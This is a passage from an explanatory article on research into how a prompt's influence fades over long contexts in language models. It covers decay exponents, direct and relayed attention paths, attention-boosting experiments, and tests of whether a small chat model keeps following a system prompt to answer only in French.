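Beyond the first few layers, most exponents for trained models were between about 0.55 and 0.7. An exponent of 0.6 means that 8% of the offset at 16 tokens remains at 1,024 tokens. The last layer of the untrained Pythia-160m had an exponent of 0.36, which leaves 22%. So training makes the prompt's influence fade faster in these models. Most of the change in Pythia-160m happened between training steps 128 and 512, before the first token had become an attention sink.

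Prompts that differed more produced a bigger offset, but it faded at about the same rate. In the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m, $\alpha$ was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word. For paraphrases, the offset faded somewhat more slowly, with $\alpha$ at 0.59.

The prompt's influence on the last layer of Pythia-1b also faded more slowly when Xiang shuffled the sentences of the Wikipedia passages that followed it, with $\alpha$ falling from 0.60 to 0.48 for one-word differences. Shuffling had no such effect in untrained models. Coherent text may give the deeper layers recent material that is more useful than the prompt, though Xiang did not test this. If so, the prompt loses influence partly because each later token draws more attention when the text is coherent, and not only because there are more tokens.

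These results come from one researcher working on a laptop, and the largest model has 1.5 billion parameters. The measurements of $\alpha$ come from models without instruction tuning, and the prompts were sentences from articles and stories rather than instructions. A system prompt might keep its influence for longer in a chatbot trained to obey it. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the chat version of LLaMA2-7B gave the system prompt more attention than the base version did, although its attention still declined.

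### What the two paths contribute

Xiang also measured the direct and relay parts of the offset separately in Pythia-160m. In the untrained model, the relay accounted for 73% of the remaining offset in layer 2 and 97% in layer 11. The direct part faded with an exponent of about 0.68, while the relay part in the deepest layers hardly faded at all. The relay therefore explains why the prompt's influence lasts so long in untrained models.

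By step 512, the relay part was fading much faster, with exponents between 0.38 and 0.52. Xiang concludes that training suppresses the relay. That conclusion is less secure for the finished model, where the relay still made up about half of the late offset and its exponent in the deeper layers had dropped back to about 0.2. The direct part had an exponent of about 0.4, yet the two parts together faded faster than either, with an exponent of about 0.6.

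This is possible because the two parts can partly cancel. Suppose the direct part is 10 and the relay part is −6, for a total of 4. If they shrink to 5 and −4, the total is 1. The direct part has halved and the relay part has lost a third, but the total has fallen by three quarters. Partial cancellation occurred in the finished model, so neither path's exponent shows how quickly the prompt's overall influence fades.

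Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) completely blocked a larger model, Mistral, from attending to its original instructions once the conversation had gone on long enough. Its recall of 20 facts fell from nearly perfect to 11%, and it broke the rules of its persona more often. Both effects began at the turn where the block was due to start. So in this model, information relayed through later tokens could not replace direct attention to the instructions.

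A built-in limit on how far back a model can attend has the same effect. The first version of Mistral 7B lets each layer attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, although stacked layers could in theory pass along information from about 131,000 tokens back. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) found that the model could retrieve a piece of information from 4,089 tokens away but not from 4,098.

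A model may depend more on direct attention to the prompt when it retrieves an exact fact than when it follows a general instruction. Dongre and colleagues found that some models kept pursuing the goal they were given after almost all attention to it was gone. Others failed even though a simple classifier could still read the goal from their internal vectors, so information can remain in a model without affecting what it writes.

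### Misleading weights and effective boosts

Xiang also checked whether attention from later tokens to the prompt predicted how fast the offset faded. It did only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, most of the influence reached later tokens indirectly, through the tokens in between. After that, attention sinks within the prompt dominated the weights. Weighting the attention by the value vectors did not solve the problem.

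Yet raising the same attention slowed the fading. At a position that can see $n$ tokens, Xiang added

$$s\,\ln\frac{n}{m}$$

to the score of every prompt token except the first, where $s$ sets the strength. This multiplies each exponential by $(n/m)^s$, so the boost grows with the text. For a 30-token prompt in a text of 1,000 tokens, uniform attention gives the prompt a mass of 0.03. Ignoring the exception for the first token, a strength of 0.5 raises that to 0.15, and a strength of 1 to 0.51.

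Any strong change to attention might alter the offset, so a control applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the shared text. The table gives the results for the trained Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text, so an increase means worse predictions.

| Boosted tokens | Strength $s$ | $\alpha$ in layer 6 | $\alpha$ in layer 11 | Change in perplexity |
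|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| Prompt | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | +2.6% |
| Placebo | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| Prompt | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Placebo | 1 | 0.34 | 0.53 | +10.3% |

At either strength, boosting the prompt slowed the fading more than boosting the placebo did. Boosting the prompt enough to lower $\alpha$ in layer 11 to about 0.5 raised perplexity by 2.6%, while doing the same with the placebo raised it by 10.3%. The placebo had a sizeable effect in layer 6, presumably because the tokens just after the prompt have already absorbed information from the prompt. The extra benefit of boosting the prompt itself is good evidence that attention to the prompt tokens matters.

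The boost works even though the prompt's total attention is a poor measure of its influence, because the total can barely change while attention to an important word falls sharply. Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to a sink in the prompt and 0.02 to the word "French". Later the sink still has 0.50, but "French" has only 0.005. The prompt's total attention has dropped by 3%, while the contribution of "French" has dropped by 75%. Multiplying the weight of "French" by four would restore its contribution.

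Weighting by value vectors removes sinks whose values are small, but it leaves other errors in place. A comma in the prompt may contribute a long vector that is the same for both prompts and so adds nothing to the offset. The measure also can't detect the cancellation between the direct and relay parts.

Xiang also argues that dilution is necessary for forgetting, because the forgetting disappears when the boost compensates for dilution. This is convincing for untrained models, whose attention is nearly uniform to begin with. In those models, a boost of strength 1 lowered $\alpha$ in the last measured layer from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, the same boost left exponents of 0.11 to 0.29. Xiang then tuned the boost for each head to stop its attention to the prompt from falling. The tuning never quite succeeded, yet the offset now grew with distance, and perplexity rose by at least 140%.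 A boost that strong could mask other causes of forgetting, such as weaker contributions from the prompt's tokens, so this result can't show that dilution was the only cause.

### Answering only in French

To test behaviour, Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct the system prompt "answer only in French" and had it write 2,048-token responses. Without a boost, 31% of the responses were entirely in French, compared with 94% at a boost strength of 0.5. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share was 84% without a boost and between 94% and 100% with every boost tried.

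One of those was a constant boost with the same average strength as the growing one, and it worked as well. A constant boost raises the prompt's attention but does not stop its share from shrinking as the text gets longer. If the shrinking itself made the model abandon French, the growing boost, which was designed to cancel it, should have done better. The overall amount of attention the instruction got seems to have mattered instead, at least over 2,048 tokens.

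A test over eight turns gave a similar result. In each turn, the user asked the 1.5B model in English for the next chapter of a story.

| Boost | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Growing, weaker | 84% |
| Constant, weaker | 84% |
| Growing, stronger | 91% |
| Constant, stronger | 88% |

Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the largest difference, between 78% and 91%, is four conversations. Xiang therefore calls the improvement a trend. Even without a boost, the share of French fell only from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 afterwards, so there was little drift to correct.

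The boosts also had the side effect of making the model discuss the instruction itself more often. When the 1.5B model had to write a response of fixed length, the share of responses that did this in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of that text was filler after the story had ended, and the problem was much smaller in the late turns of the conversations, where replies could end naturally.

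### Influence carried by the generated text

The French test does not show whether the later parts of a response stay in French because of the instruction or because of the French already written.

Xiang looked for influence carried by the text. Models wrote freely after prompts that differed in a detail, wording, genre or language, and a simple classifier then predicted from a short stretch of the text which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, wording or genre. For language, it was still right 81% of the time with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% with Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was small, with three scenes and 32 texts per prompt.

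When the text after the prompt was the same in both runs, however, the difference between an English and a French prompt faded almost as fast as a one-word difference. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, the exponents were 0.54 to 0.65 for language and 0.61 to 0.69 for a single word. The prompt made the first words French, and each French word made the next one more likely to be French, so the language persisted through the text rather than through an especially lasting internal memory of the prompt. This chain sometimes broke in Qwen, where between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts in each scene switched language partway through.

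The theorem is consistent with this. It implies that two prompts followed by the same text must eventually give nearly the same next-token prediction. In free generation the texts differ, and they may differ because of the prompts. Even very small direct effects can add up. If the prompt had a $1/t$ chance of changing token $t$, it would change about 2.3 tokens on average between the 1,000th and the 10,000th.

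Generated text can preserve mistakes in the same way. *SysBench* replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones and found that the model followed the system prompt better in later turns. The gain was clearest when later messages depended on earlier ones, and was largest in ERNIE-4, whose performance had fallen steeply over the conversation. When the messages were independent, the gain was no larger than random variation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect, in which earlier hallucinations may influence later responses in a conversation.

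Some drift may begin with a single mistake. If a chatbot told to answer in French replies once in English, that reply becomes part of the context and makes another English reply more likely, even if attention to the system prompt has not changed. Repeating the system prompt or boosting attention to it could reduce drift just by preventing the first mistake, and the results would look the same as if the intervention had affected every reply.

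An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by letting a chatbot follow a system prompt to answer in French for several turns, then blocking all further attention to that prompt. If the next reply were still in French, the earlier text would be enough to sustain the behaviour. The experimenter would then restore attention to the system prompt and replace the earlier replies with English translations. A return to French would show that the system prompt can still override the earlier replies. To test whether that control depended on the direct path, the experimenter would then block attention to the system prompt from the new response tokens alone, while the user's latest message could still attend to it.
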